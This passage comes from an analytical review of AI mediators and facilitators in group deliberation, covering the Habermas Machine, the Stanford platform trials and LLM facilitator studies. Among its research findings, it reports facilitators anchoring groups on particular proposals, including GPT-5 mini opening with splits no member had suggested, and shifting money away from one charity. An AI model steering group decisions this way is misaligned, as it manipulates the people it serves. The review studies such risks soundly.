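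People might converge just from learning what others think. To test this, the researchers recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who wrote opinions as the mediated groups had but then rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement index fell by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about two points. The difference between this result and the mediated groups' result was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the mediated groups' convergence did not come from answering the same survey twice or from reading four strangers' paragraphs.

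The control group was a limited test of discussion without a mediator, though. The paper's summary says that convergence did not occur when people "directly exchanged views, unmediated", but people in the control group could only read and rate views, not reply to one another. We can't tell from this experiment whether a conversation between the same five people would have brought them together or driven them apart.

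The control groups also skipped the critique stage, so they differed from the mediated groups in more than one way. Members of the mediated groups read a text that combined several people's reasons, thought about it again in order to criticise it, and learned where the group stood, or at least the machine's estimate of it. Convergence caused by the first two would support the case for AI mediation, but the third could produce convergence through conformity alone. A better control would give people a plain list of the arguments on each side, with no common position, and ask them to criticise it.

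In an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned as a main test, positions converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. That experiment had no critique stage, so critiques don't seem to be necessary for convergence. Tessler and colleagues suggest that caucus mediation itself may produce the effect, whether the mediator is a human or a machine. The evidence is weak, because members in those rounds had also read the machine's statement, and because the analysis selected rounds in which the human had written something unusually good. If the suggestion is right, the convergence doesn't depend on the machine having some special power over people. The method would still be in question, because an amateur mediator working for a bonus could also manufacture agreement by telling five separated people what they jointly believe.

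### The drift towards majorities

Of the 803 rounds that began with a disagreement, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent, depending on the set of participants, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Members' ratings also shifted towards the majority's side on average.

Careless answering can't easily explain this drift, because random switching would weaken it. If each member of a 4–1 group had a one in ten chance of switching sides at random, then on average 0.4 people would leave the majority and 0.1 would leave the minority, so majorities would shrink.

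A drift towards the majority can be reasonable. Four people will usually think of more arguments than one, and if four out of five strangers privately reached the same conclusion, that is some reason to take it seriously. But conformity would produce the same drift. Tessler and colleagues checked one version of this worry, that members moved only because they kept reading statements on the majority's side. For each group, they calculated the fraction of statements that fell on the majority's side of the median member's opinion, using the same yes-to-no scale of text embeddings they had used to measure the minority's weight. They then tested whether groups with a higher fraction moved further towards the majority.

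They found no significant relationship (slope 0.058, standard error 0.07), and they conclude that any movement came from the contents of the statements, not from mere exposure to the majority's view. The result doesn't support such a firm conclusion. These figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.20, so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with one more than three times as large as the estimate.

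### The assembly of 200

The online assembly with 200 representative UK residents provides a different kind of evidence. In the other experiments, groups discussed different questions. Here, all the groups discussed the same nine, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. Agreement within groups rose as it had before, and Tessler and colleagues found some evidence of a common shift on five of the nine questions:

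| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | p < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | p < 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | p < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | p < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | p < 0.05 |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the change in ratings was small enough to be due to chance. Because there were nine questions to test, any single result would normally need a p-value below about 0.006 (0.05 divided by nine) to be trusted. The shifts on prisons and asylum easily meet that standard, but the other three are more doubtful.

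People can also shift in the same direction without reaching agreement. On asylum, support in the assembly rose from 39 to 51 percent, which left members more evenly divided than before.

The groups in the assembly all had the same mediator, which could by itself make them move the same way. If it tends to phrase the case for prison reform more attractively than the case against, 40 groups of five will drift towards prison reform together, and they will appear to have reached the same conclusion independently. Habermas's theory offers a more flattering explanation, that the groups all heard the same arguments and were persuaded by the better ones. That explanation is somewhat plausible for a conventional deliberative poll, because each group has its own moderator and its own conversation.

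The pattern of results counts against the simplest version of this suspicion. Researchers have often found that language models lean left, and a leftward push could explain the shifts on prisons, asylum and the minimum wage. But it would not explain why support for encouraging national pride rose by 15 points, as much as support for reducing prison numbers, or why opposition to free childcare, if it changed at all, increased.

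### What the slant tests could have missed

The researchers tested directly for bias in the assembly. For each group and question, they calculated the fraction of statements on the "agree" side of the median member's opinion and checked whether this fraction predicted the proportion of members who moved towards agreeing. The slope was 0.11 (standard error 0.07, p = 0.152). Tessler and colleagues say that this "argues against" the idea that the model's bias caused the shifts. In the paper's summary they go further, saying that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

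These figures give a rough estimate of how large an effect the test could have missed. If both quantities are fractions, as the description suggests, a slope of 0.11 means that 11 more members in every hundred would move toward "agree" in a group that saw only statements on that side than in a group that saw none. The 95 percent interval runs from about −3 to 25. A more realistic comparison is between a group that saw balanced statements and one whose statements all leaned the same way. This halves the best estimate to between five and six members in every hundred, and the upper limit to about 12.

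Support for easier asylum rose by 12 points. With a standard error of 0.07, the test can't exclude that one-sided statements, if the assembly got them, accounted for most of a shift that size. It doesn't show that this happened, and the paper gives no sign that the statements on asylum were so one-sided, but a test this imprecise offers only weak reassurance. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of the estimate would require a standard error of about 0.025, and so roughly eight times as much data.

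The measure of slant also shares the weaknesses of the yes-to-no scale. Positions on that scale match people's own ratings only loosely, and noise this large tends to make any real relationship look weaker than it is. Because the scale ignores reasons, a statement on prisons could give two vivid arguments for reducing numbers and one weak argument for keeping them, and still count as neutral.

An experiment could settle this more directly than any reanalysis. Researchers could randomly assign groups to see statements tilted slightly one way or the other, then measure how far each group moved. If people moved with the tilt and rated the tilted statements as highly as balanced ones, their endorsement would not protect against steering.

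### Whether people change places

The agreement index measures how divided a group is, but not whose opinions changed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this with "opinion mixing", which is how much deliberation changes people's order when ranked from least to most in favour.

Suppose that four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion. The table shows two possible outcomes:

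| Member | Before | After (A) | After (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Carol | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Both outcomes contain the scores 3, 4, 6 and 7, so the average and the spread are identical, and a researcher who looked only at those would report the same amount of convergence. In outcome A, the two people at the extremes have become more moderate but everyone is still in the same order, as one would expect if they were moving towards the middle out of politeness. In outcome B, Asha has come round to the proposal and Dev has turned against it.

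Goyal and colleagues measure the difference with Kendall's tau, a standard statistic that compares every possible pair of people:

τ = (pairs still in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Outcome A keeps all six pairs in order, so τ = 1. Outcome B keeps three and reverses three, so τ = 0. Lower values mean more mixing. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, however large, τ stays at 1, which makes τ useful for detecting a common push.

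They applied the measure to two online deliberative polls that Stanford University ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants in four countries. Both polls had randomly assigned control groups, who answered the same surveys twice but received no briefing and had no discussion.

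| Poll | Median τ, deliberators | Median τ, control | Questions with more mixing among deliberators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 of 71 |
| 2023 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 of 44 |

Deliberation increased mixing on nearly every question, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small. The probability that a pair of people stays in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which gives about 62 percent for deliberators in 2022 and 65 percent for the control group. More than a third of pairs therefore changed order without deliberation, and deliberation added two or three more per hundred. Many of the changes in both groups must come from people giving slightly different answers on different days. Goyal and colleagues recognise this and stress that the measure means little without a control group.

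Their results on disagreement suggest that convergence is not proof of success. In the 2022 control group, the spread of opinion narrowed on 69 of the 71 questions, although its members had only filled in a survey twice. Among people who had deliberated, it widened on 28 of the 71. In the 2023 poll, it widened on only four of 44. So good discussion sometimes leaves people further apart, because they come to see what is at stake. A mediator that brought people together on every question would produce results unlike those of real deliberation.

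The Habermas Machine does not seem to push everyone the same way, given the lack of movement on Brexit. Its experiments also produced some movement in both directions, since minorities grew in at least a fifth of the divided rounds. That would be hard to explain if everyone had shifted in parallel, although random changes of answer would also produce some of this movement. The main paper doesn't report a rank correlation (τ), but DeepMind has published the data, so other researchers could calculate it for the mediated groups and for the control group that only read opinions. If mediation had worked mainly by pushing everyone the same way, the two figures should be about the same.

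More mixing would not prove that people had reasoned well. Bored participants who answered at random would mix thoroughly. A misleading argument would also produce mixing if some participants were more gullible than others.

### Whether reasons did the work

Goyal and colleagues looked for the causes of opinion change in a third event, *Shaping Our Future*, which brought together 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities in 2021. They had transcripts of every small-group discussion and used a language model to score 6,232 statements on whether the speaker supported the proposal, whether the statement contained something new, and how well the speaker justified it.

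Groups' opinions shifted toward the views expressed in their discussions. Each extra point of average support in a discussion, scored from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), went with a 1.6-point rise (out of 10) in the group's opinion of the proposal. The link was stronger where speakers had justified their views better. New information made no detectable difference.

This looks like encouraging evidence that reasons matter, but the model scored statements as "justified" based on whether they included "examples or anecdotes". A moving story therefore counted, while a careful argument without an example might not have. The results are also correlational. People who had already changed their minds while reading the briefing would have spoken in favour of the proposal, making it seem that the discussion caused a change that had come before it.

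To reduce this problem, Goyal and colleagues looked separately at people who said nothing about a given proposal, on average 28 percent of the group. Their views also shifted with the discussion, by 1.19 points for each extra point of support, and good justification made an even bigger difference for them. Listening seems to be enough to change some minds. This is modestly encouraging for AI mediation, where users never speak to each other. But the silent participants had heard real people defend their views, which is different from reading a machine's synthesis of them.

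Researchers could analyze the Habermas Machine's statements in a similar way to check whether people changed their views more after reading statements with good reasons than after reading vague ones. If the vague statements worked equally well, the reasons probably didn't cause the convergence.

### Whether it lasts, and what people learned

Participants rated their positions for the second time immediately after the session. The paper reports no later ratings, so nobody knows whether these opinions lasted. The assembly met for three weeks, which would have made a short follow-up easy, but it took up three new questions each week. An hour after reading a well-written compromise, people may still be under its influence, or they may want to seem cooperative. Opinions based on reasons a person has understood should be more likely to last a month.

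There is slightly more evidence on what people learned. Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 follow-up that participants surveyed after the sessions often said they had learned about other viewpoints and the issue itself. Participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The answers about pressure matter most here because they are evidence against the crudest kind of manufactured convergence, though not against subtler kinds, since someone moved by skilful wording would not feel pressured. People who say they have learned about the other side may also overestimate how much. A much better test, which would take a few minutes, is to ask a supporter of lowering the voting age to write the best case against it, then ask opponents whether they recognise their own view.

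### Agreement as a target

Some critics think the whole exercise starts from a mistake about what agreement is for, and Habermas was one of them. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), he told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and seemed to be using his name for promotion without his approval. Simanaitis (2026), in *Advantages of the Principled Public Sphere Part 2*, quotes a *New Yorker* essay by Alex Ross, published after Habermas's death, that describes him as "horrified" by the project.

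DeepMind's researchers read Habermas as saying that ideal deliberation leads to agreement, and they built a system that searches for the text that gets the most agreement. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* questions the nature of the agreement such a system produces. As Zaghouani explains Volpe's argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not as its goal. People have to talk as though agreement were possible, because otherwise giving reasons would be pointless, but they aren't committed to reaching it.

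Palomo Hernández makes the same point with a distinction from Habermas's work. In communicative action, people try to persuade others with reasons and are open to being persuaded themselves, while in strategic action they try to get their way. Success depends on the attitude people bring to the discussion, so one that ends in disagreement can still be a complete success. In a late article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". He also thought that any decision should remain open to challenge, since the participants might be wrong. On Palomo Hernández's account, the Habermas Machine does the opposite, because it succeeds only if it produces an agreed text and it treats that text as final.

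Habermas did give agreement an important role, however. His discourse principle holds that norms are valid only if they could win the agreement of everyone concerned "in their capacity as participants in a practical discourse" (Habermas, 1998). The last phrase explains most of the dispute. Agreement is evidence that a rule is justified because people have tested the rule against each other's objections. If a system finds a text that people will accept without that testing, their agreement no longer provides that evidence.

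In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine is meant to find common ground, which is looser than consensus. For example, a statement that records where a group disagrees could set the agenda for the next meeting. They describe its outputs as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject, and say AI should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective".

This reply answers the charge that the machine inevitably ends the argument, at least when a well-run process uses the text as a draft. It is less convincing about the experiments, because members could give the statements low ratings but had no option to say that the group had not agreed. The reply would be stronger if the researchers counted how often the machine wrote that a group was divided, and checked whether it did so more often when the group really was.

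The data on positions weaken another of Palomo Hernández's objections. He argues that the machine takes people's preferences as given and just adds them up, whereas deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be. But some participants changed their positions, and the researchers had trained the system on endorsement and quality ratings, with no reward for changing anyone's mind. He allows that the machine might lead people to reflect on their own, but objects that they would be reflecting privately on a text that software has optimised for approval, with no public exchange of reasons. Whether that counts as deliberation depends partly on the definition. The experiments didn't test the practical question of whether people who reflect this way can defend their new views when challenged.

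Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) extend the criticism from this machine to the wider enthusiasm for using AI to fix democracy in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*. They worry that treating disagreement as a technical problem takes the politics out of deliberation. This worry is most serious when the disagreement comes from conflicting interests. Landlords and tenants, for example, may endorse the same paragraph about fair rents while wanting incompatible laws.

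### Contact between participants

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a technology ethics researcher, raises a different objection in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. He imagines people in separate pods making policy by communicating only with the machine, and he doesn't think this deserves to be called deliberation. He thinks much of the value of deliberation comes from the friction that the system removes, because people learn what an opponent cares about by seeing that opponent's anger or distress. He also points out that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not respect, trust or empathy. Without those measures, he argues, nobody can tell whether the machine helped people engage with each other or only found wording they could all accept.

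Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, adds an example from his time as a labour organiser. A well-run union holds long one-to-one conversations, surveys its members and meets after work until its leaders find a position that at least 90 percent will support, which is the level it needs for a strike. Along the way, members learn how to disagree and compromise, and they use those skills elsewhere. The example also shows that real agreement has to hold when people have something to lose. Unlike someone who endorses a statement on a screen, a member who votes to strike may lose weeks of pay, and will want to know that the others mean it.

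In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues accept that mediation in caucus does little to build trust, but they point out that some deliberations need trust more than others. They also ask critics to consider the millions of people who are affected by an in-person assembly's decision but aren't in the room. The assembly is a rich experience for its members but offers these people nothing, while a digital process could include many of them.

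That is a fair point about costs, and it makes the choice depend on what people get from taking part. If a short private exchange with a machine helps them understand their opponents somewhat, offering it to a million people could be worth more than giving a hundred people a much better experience. If it only gives them a text to approve, including more people would mostly add approvals. Sætra's missing measures would help show which is the case, and researchers could easily add them to the existing protocol.

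### Trust in the machine

People may also endorse a statement because they think a computer has worked out objectively what the group believes. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the AI ethics research group MINT, they argue that participants may trust the process because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. In a passage that Pearce quotes, they note that different voting procedures can produce "very different collective choices from the same inputs", and that changing the model's settings would change which statements it selects.

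In the example of five imaginary voters who disagreed about the voting age, lowering it to 16 won under the Schulze method, but keeping it at 18 could have won under plurality voting with the same ballots. A member who saw only the winning text would not know that a different and equally familiar rule might have reversed the result. The participants in the experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and outside raters found them less partisan than the human ones. Sætra warns that people who assume a text is neutral may examine it less critically.

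In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues worry more about the opposite problem. Psychologists have found that people often distrust algorithms even when the algorithms outperform humans, a tendency called algorithm aversion. If that happened here, participants would have endorsed the machine's statements less than the statements deserved. Both reactions are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the setting. The senior participants in the South Korean experiment dismissed the AI system's messages when they represented a lone junior's view, but people might be more trusting of messages presented as everyone's view.

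A simple experiment would separate these effects. Researchers would show groups the same statements, tell some that a machine wrote them and others that a person did, and explain to a third set the voting rule the software used to choose between drafts. If endorsement or convergence fell once people understood the rule, part of the original result would have come from misplaced trust.

AI mediators could also let participants check a statement. Zaghouani proposes linking each clause to the contributions that seem to have led to it. The system would test each link by removing a contribution and regenerating the text to see whether the clause disappears. Every statement would include a line naming the conflicts it had not resolved. Participants could challenge up to three clauses per round, with extra challenges for people from underrepresented groups, and nothing would take effect until people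 had approved it. Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint and has not tried it on a real group. But the removal test would address manufactured convergence quite directly, because if a clause still appeared after the system removed every opinion that might have prompted it, the clause most likely came from the machine.

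## AI facilitators in live discussion

An AI facilitator manages the conversation while people still talk to each other, so it avoids one of the main objections to the Habermas Machine.

A facilitator mostly makes small decisions about timing. In the first few minutes, the facilitator explains the task and gets everyone to say something. After that, the facilitator has to judge every minute or so who should speak next, whether a silent member wants to come in, whether a digression is useful, or whether the group has finished with a topic or is only tired of it. Towards the end, the facilitator makes sure the group produces what it met to produce. Researchers have automated this work with fixed rules for turns and time, language models that recap what people have said, and language models that intervene when they find signs of a bad discussion.

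### Turn-taking by rule

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, built for Fishkin's deliberative polls, relies mostly on fixed rules. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how the platform runs a video discussion, ideally among 8 to 15 people.

A recording introduces each proposal, and the screen shows arguments for and against it. To speak, participants click a button and join a queue that everyone can see. A turn lasts up to 45 seconds, and then the next person's microphone comes on. Participants can also interrupt for 15 seconds, mostly to report a sound problem or ask for clarification. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a written nudge. Someone who has said nothing for about three minutes gets a private one, which may mention the argument the group has discussed least. A human moderator would usually have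 to single out a quiet person in front of the group.

Participants can call a vote on moving to the next proposal, which passes if at least two people and more than half of those who respond are in favour. If a group overruns its time on a proposal by 20 percent, the software moves it on anyway. In a typical deliberative poll, members spend the last 15 minutes writing, ranking and editing questions for a panel of experts, and choose two to submit.

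Little of this involves generative AI. Software transcribes the discussion, estimates whether a remark is abusive and tracks which arguments have come up, but human supervisors decide what to do about abuse. The platform never summarises the discussion or corrects a false statement, because Stanford's rules for human moderators forbid both. The software therefore has few ways to influence the result, but a confident falsehood goes unanswered unless another participant or the on-screen briefing material contradicts it.

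In early tests, the designers tried a queue that reordered speakers to share speaking time more equally. They chose a simple queue instead because people preferred one they could understand, even though it shared time slightly less equally. That choice is easy to defend, but it shows that a process can become more acceptable to participants without becoming fairer.

More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and the end of 2025, in deliberations on subjects from Chile's constitution to frontier AI. Fifty-four of these deliberations had at least 100 participants. The largest was the 2022 poll on virtual worlds that Goyal and colleagues analysed. It assigned 7,863 people to discussion rooms, more than finished both surveys. Human moderators would have had to cover 1,736 hours of discussion in 19 languages.

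### The trials in Finland and Nepal

In November 2023, Finnish universities, the Finnish parliament and Stanford tested whether the platform could replace human moderators. According to Jäske (2024), in *Demokratiateemaryhmä*, the organisers invited 30,000 people at random, chose 671 of them by quota, and paid each €200 for a weekend. The participants discussed four citizens' initiatives: legalising cannabis, allowing a trial of supervised drug-use rooms, easing the fuel tax and abolishing a tax on diesel vehicles.

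Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* reports that the organisers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, meet by video with a human moderator, or use the automated platform. According to Samforsk's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), 237 people used the platform, and the organisers hired 23 moderators for the other groups.

The organisers published their results in Finnish (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*). According to a summary by Gelauff and colleagues, the main finding was that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that automation doesn't ruin a deliberative poll. But with just over 200 people in each setting, the trial could have missed differences of several percentage points.

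Similar shifts in opinion are also weaker evidence about moderation than they seem. People in all three settings had read a balanced briefing and heard from experts, and this may have changed more minds than the small-group discussions did. Earlier research on citizens' juries found that members' attitudes changed more while they were gathering information and reflecting than during formal discussion. If the same was true in Finland, a poor moderator and an excellent one might have produced the same shift. Comparing what people said and how well they answered each other would be a better test of the moderator.

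The human moderators also set a low bar, since a deliberative poll asks them mainly to keep a queue of speakers, which software can do, and otherwise to intervene as little as possible. The trial doesn't show that the software can match an experienced facilitator who draws out a conflict and helps people work through it. The researchers also weren't fully independent of the platform. Fishkin co-wrote a conference paper comparing the three settings, *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, with Lindell and colleagues.

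A 2025 trial in Nepal compared an audio-only version of the platform with in-person discussion of agricultural policy. Gelauff, who also co-wrote the Nepal study, and his colleagues write that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" there despite greater technical difficulties. This is encouraging for countries with poor internet connections, although the session lasted only 90 minutes.

### Facilitators that talk

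In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), all from Google DeepMind, tested what happens when language models join a group's conversation. They ran two studies with 879 participants in total, in groups of three.

Each group completed three rounds. In each round, every member privately divided a budget among three charities, the group discussed the division by text for five minutes, then each member divided the budget again. The charities came from a list of nine, with causes such as animal welfare, orphans and women's rights. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the final allocations and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed. Participants knew this, so they had a reason to agree even if they weren't convinced.

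The first study, with 204 people, compared the language models Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. In the second study, each of the 225 groups had one round without a facilitator, one with a summarising facilitator and one with a questioning facilitator, in random order. Both facilitators ran on Gemini.

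The summarising facilitator had instructions to speak rarely, restate people's views in one to three sentences, point out common themes and never suggest a split of its own. The questioning facilitator could speak only when it detected one of six problems. The table shows how often it diagnosed each one:

| Problem | Sign | Response | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Quick agreement without reasons | Ask for a reason, or check that everyone agrees | 636 |
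| Parallel monologues | People give reasons but don't respond to each other | Invite them to respond | 380 |
| Uneven participation | One or two people dominate | Make room for the quiet member | 277 |
| Deadlock | The group is stuck between two splits | Point out the options in between | 253 |
| Low effort | One-word answers | Ask for a brief reason | 84 |
| Drift | Side conversations | Return to the decision | 52 |

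The most common diagnosis was premature consensus. In those 636 cases, the model chose to check whether everyone agreed 525 times and to ask for reasons only 63 times. A group that has agreed too quickly can answer "yes" when asked if everyone agrees, without thinking any further.

### Whether groups agreed more

Parisi and colleagues measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for agreement:

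α = 1 − (differences between members on the same charity / differences between all the allocations, whichever charity they are for)

They rescaled it so that identical splits score 100 and chance-level agreement scores 25. If the three members of a group choose splits of 50/30/20, 40/40/20 and 60/20/20, they score about 78, because they agree on the third charity and differ moderately on the other two.

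The score can mislead when people want to divide the money almost equally. If each of three members gives 34 percent to a different charity and 33 percent to each of the others, they score 0, although their splits are almost the same. This probably didn't affect the conclusion, because the researchers also measured the distance between members' splits and again found only small differences between the conditions.

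| Facilitator | Average score before | Average score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 |
| Summarising | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 |
| Questioning | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 |

Neither facilitator made a statistically significant difference. Groups with the questioning facilitator gained slightly less than groups with none, although Parisi and colleagues describe the effects as "consistently positive". The standard errors imply that the summarising facilitator's true effect was probably between a loss of three points and a gain of nine, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for this task.

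The task left little room for a facilitator to increase agreement. Without one, the median score after discussion was already 91.1 in the first round, and it was 100, or complete agreement, in the second and third. But a quarter of the unfacilitated discussions ended with scores below about 72, and a facilitator might have helped those groups. The researchers could look for a benefit among the groups that disagreed most at the start.

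The experiment was also a harsh test of the questioning facilitator, because the five-minute game rewarded the hasty agreement that the facilitator was partly meant to slow down. In one discussion, it asked what had influenced people's splits, and then whether anyone wanted to build on someone else's idea. When time ran out, the group had agreed only that the women's charity should come first. Those questions might have led to a better-considered decision if the group had had another ten minutes, but in a five-minute discussion they used up time the group needed to settle the numbers.

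### Where the money went

Some decisions changed even though consensus barely did. Final allocations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Each group divided its budget among three charities, so the average share was a third, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity.

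Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators did this by repeating people's proposals. Once someone has mentioned a number, later judgments tend to stay near it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A facilitator that repeats an unusual number makes it more prominent and may make it seem more legitimate.

One transcript from the first study shows how this can happen. A group was dividing money between two animal charities and a charity for orphans. One member started with a 40/40/20 split. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but said "I can definitely change". The facilitator, running on Gemini, brought up the option of giving the orphans nothing, then offered 50/50/0 as a proposal and asked each member to confirm it. All three had accepted within three minutes of the start. The facilitator had turned an offhand suggestion, from someone willing to change it, into the group's official proposal,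 though the group might have chosen that split anyway, since all three members preferred animals.

In another group, GPT-5 mini went further by opening with three splits, labelled A, B and C, that no member had suggested. Two of the three members replied at some point by naming a letter. The facilitators in the second study had instructions not to do this, but they still chose which proposals to repeat and when.

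The evidence that facilitators took money away from the women's charity is weaker than it seems from the transcripts. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis as a main test, and they compared nine charities under two facilitators. The reported p-value, below 0.001, would remain significant after a strict correction for 18 comparisons. However, members of the same group often ended up dividing the money identically, so three of them provide little more evidence than one. The researchers don't say whether they counted members separately. If they did, a p-value of 0.001 could be closer to 0.06 after accounting for the grouping.

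Anchoring also doesn't explain why the women's charity lost money under both facilitators, since repeating unusual proposals should sometimes raise a charity's share and sometimes lower it. A new experiment designed to test this one charity could show whether the effect is real. It should include human facilitators, since a person who keeps repeating one proposal might anchor a group just as much as a machine does.

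### Feeling included

After all three rounds, participants chose facilitated discussion as their favourite significantly more often than unfacilitated discussion. Those who preferred the summarising facilitator mostly praised its recaps, while those who preferred the questioning one mostly praised its questions. Many in both groups also said the facilitator had made the discussion more inclusive. People who cared more about how the money was allocated were less likely to prefer having no facilitator, so facilitation may appeal more when the stakes are higher. Its appeal may also fade as the novelty wears off.

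The transcripts show no gain in equality of participation. The researchers measured inequality by the variance in the number of messages each group member sent, which was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising facilitator and 2.14 with the questioning one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The three humans together sent an average of 14 messages in facilitated rounds and 15 in unfacilitated ones. The summarising facilitator wrote 186 words per discussion, more than the 128 the three humans wrote in total. In the first study, GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as many words as the human participants.

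Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but they have limited evidence that participants felt more included. After every round, participants rated how far they felt heard and understood. The average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either facilitator. The evidence for greater inclusion comes only from written comments by people explaining why they preferred a facilitated round. They also report that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, but their published questionnaire has no question about trust.

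Counting messages is also a limited way to measure inclusion. A member who speaks once and changes the group's mind has been included more than one who speaks five times and gets no reply. Researchers could instead track how often the group takes up each member's suggestions. Until then, the safest conclusion is that people liked having a facilitator, but that having one didn't make members speak more equally.

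### Reflection before discussion

An AI system can also help people prepare for a discussion and then stay out of it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

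Everyone read a short neutral briefing. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to a chatbot about their views, some answered the same underlying questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three, with no AI present. The members of each group had all prepared in the same way.

The chatbot helped people explain their main reason, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and consider how an opponent might think. It was instructed not to argue for a side, praise anyone's opinion or try to make anyone more moderate. One participant told it that people who receive help from the government should be happy to contribute to society. The chatbot asked how a work requirement would operate in practice, and the participant admitted to having no idea. When it asked how the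 principle applied if people need to be healthy to work, the participant noticed that the argument was somewhat circular. In the group discussion, the same person said that the policy might unfairly hurt people who were too ill to work.

Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 to measure the quality of political debate. It draws on Habermas's ideas about how people should reason together. In the version for this experiment, each relevant message gets a score on seven dimensions:

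| Dimension | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Ignores what others have said | Responds to it |
| Level of justification | Gives no reason | Gives at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests | Appeals to the common good or the worst-off |
| Respect for groups | Only negative about those affected | Says something positive about them |
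| Respect for demands | Only negative about others' proposals | Says something positive about them |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them | Acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | Restates a position | Proposes a compromise on the issue |

Each message's score is the sum of its points, and a group's score is the average over its relevant messages. "I'm against it" scores low, while a message that acknowledges the benefits of facial recognition, explains why scanning whole crowds goes too far and proposes searches with a warrant scores high. The index doesn't measure whether the statements are true.

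Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than groups that had watched the video. To show how large this is, the researchers divided it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary between groups:

d = difference between the averages / standard deviation = 0.31

Researchers usually call an effect of this size small to moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group has about a 59 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen video group, compared with 50 percent if the chatbot had no effect. A typical discussion contained about 20 relevant messages, so the gain is equivalent to roughly five of them each scoring one point higher on one dimension. Someone reading a single transcript would probably not notice the gain, but it could matter across thousands of discussions.

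Writing alone did not detectably improve discussions, and the chatbot groups also outscored the writing groups (d = 0.27). The chatbot's benefit therefore seems to come from responding to people's answers, not just from asking good questions. People who wrote alone ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who had watched the video, perhaps because they had spent seven minutes rehearsing their own side. They also felt they understood the policy less well, which may have been a more accurate judgment, since people tend to overestimate how well they understand a policy until they try to explain it.

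The chatbot's effect was larger in groups whose members disagreed (d = 0.38) and disappeared in like-minded groups. With only 88 like-minded groups, the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit for them. Still, a public body would want the effect to be larger where people disagree.

### How far to trust the quality scores

The main weakness of the experiment is that one language model, Gemma 4 31B, was both the chatbot and the judge. If it encouraged people to write in a style that it then scored highly, scores would rise even if the reasoning was no better. Li and colleagues had a second model rescore the messages, and the two sets of group scores agreed closely (a correlation of 0.88). But the second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is also from Google and may favor the same writing styles as Gemma.

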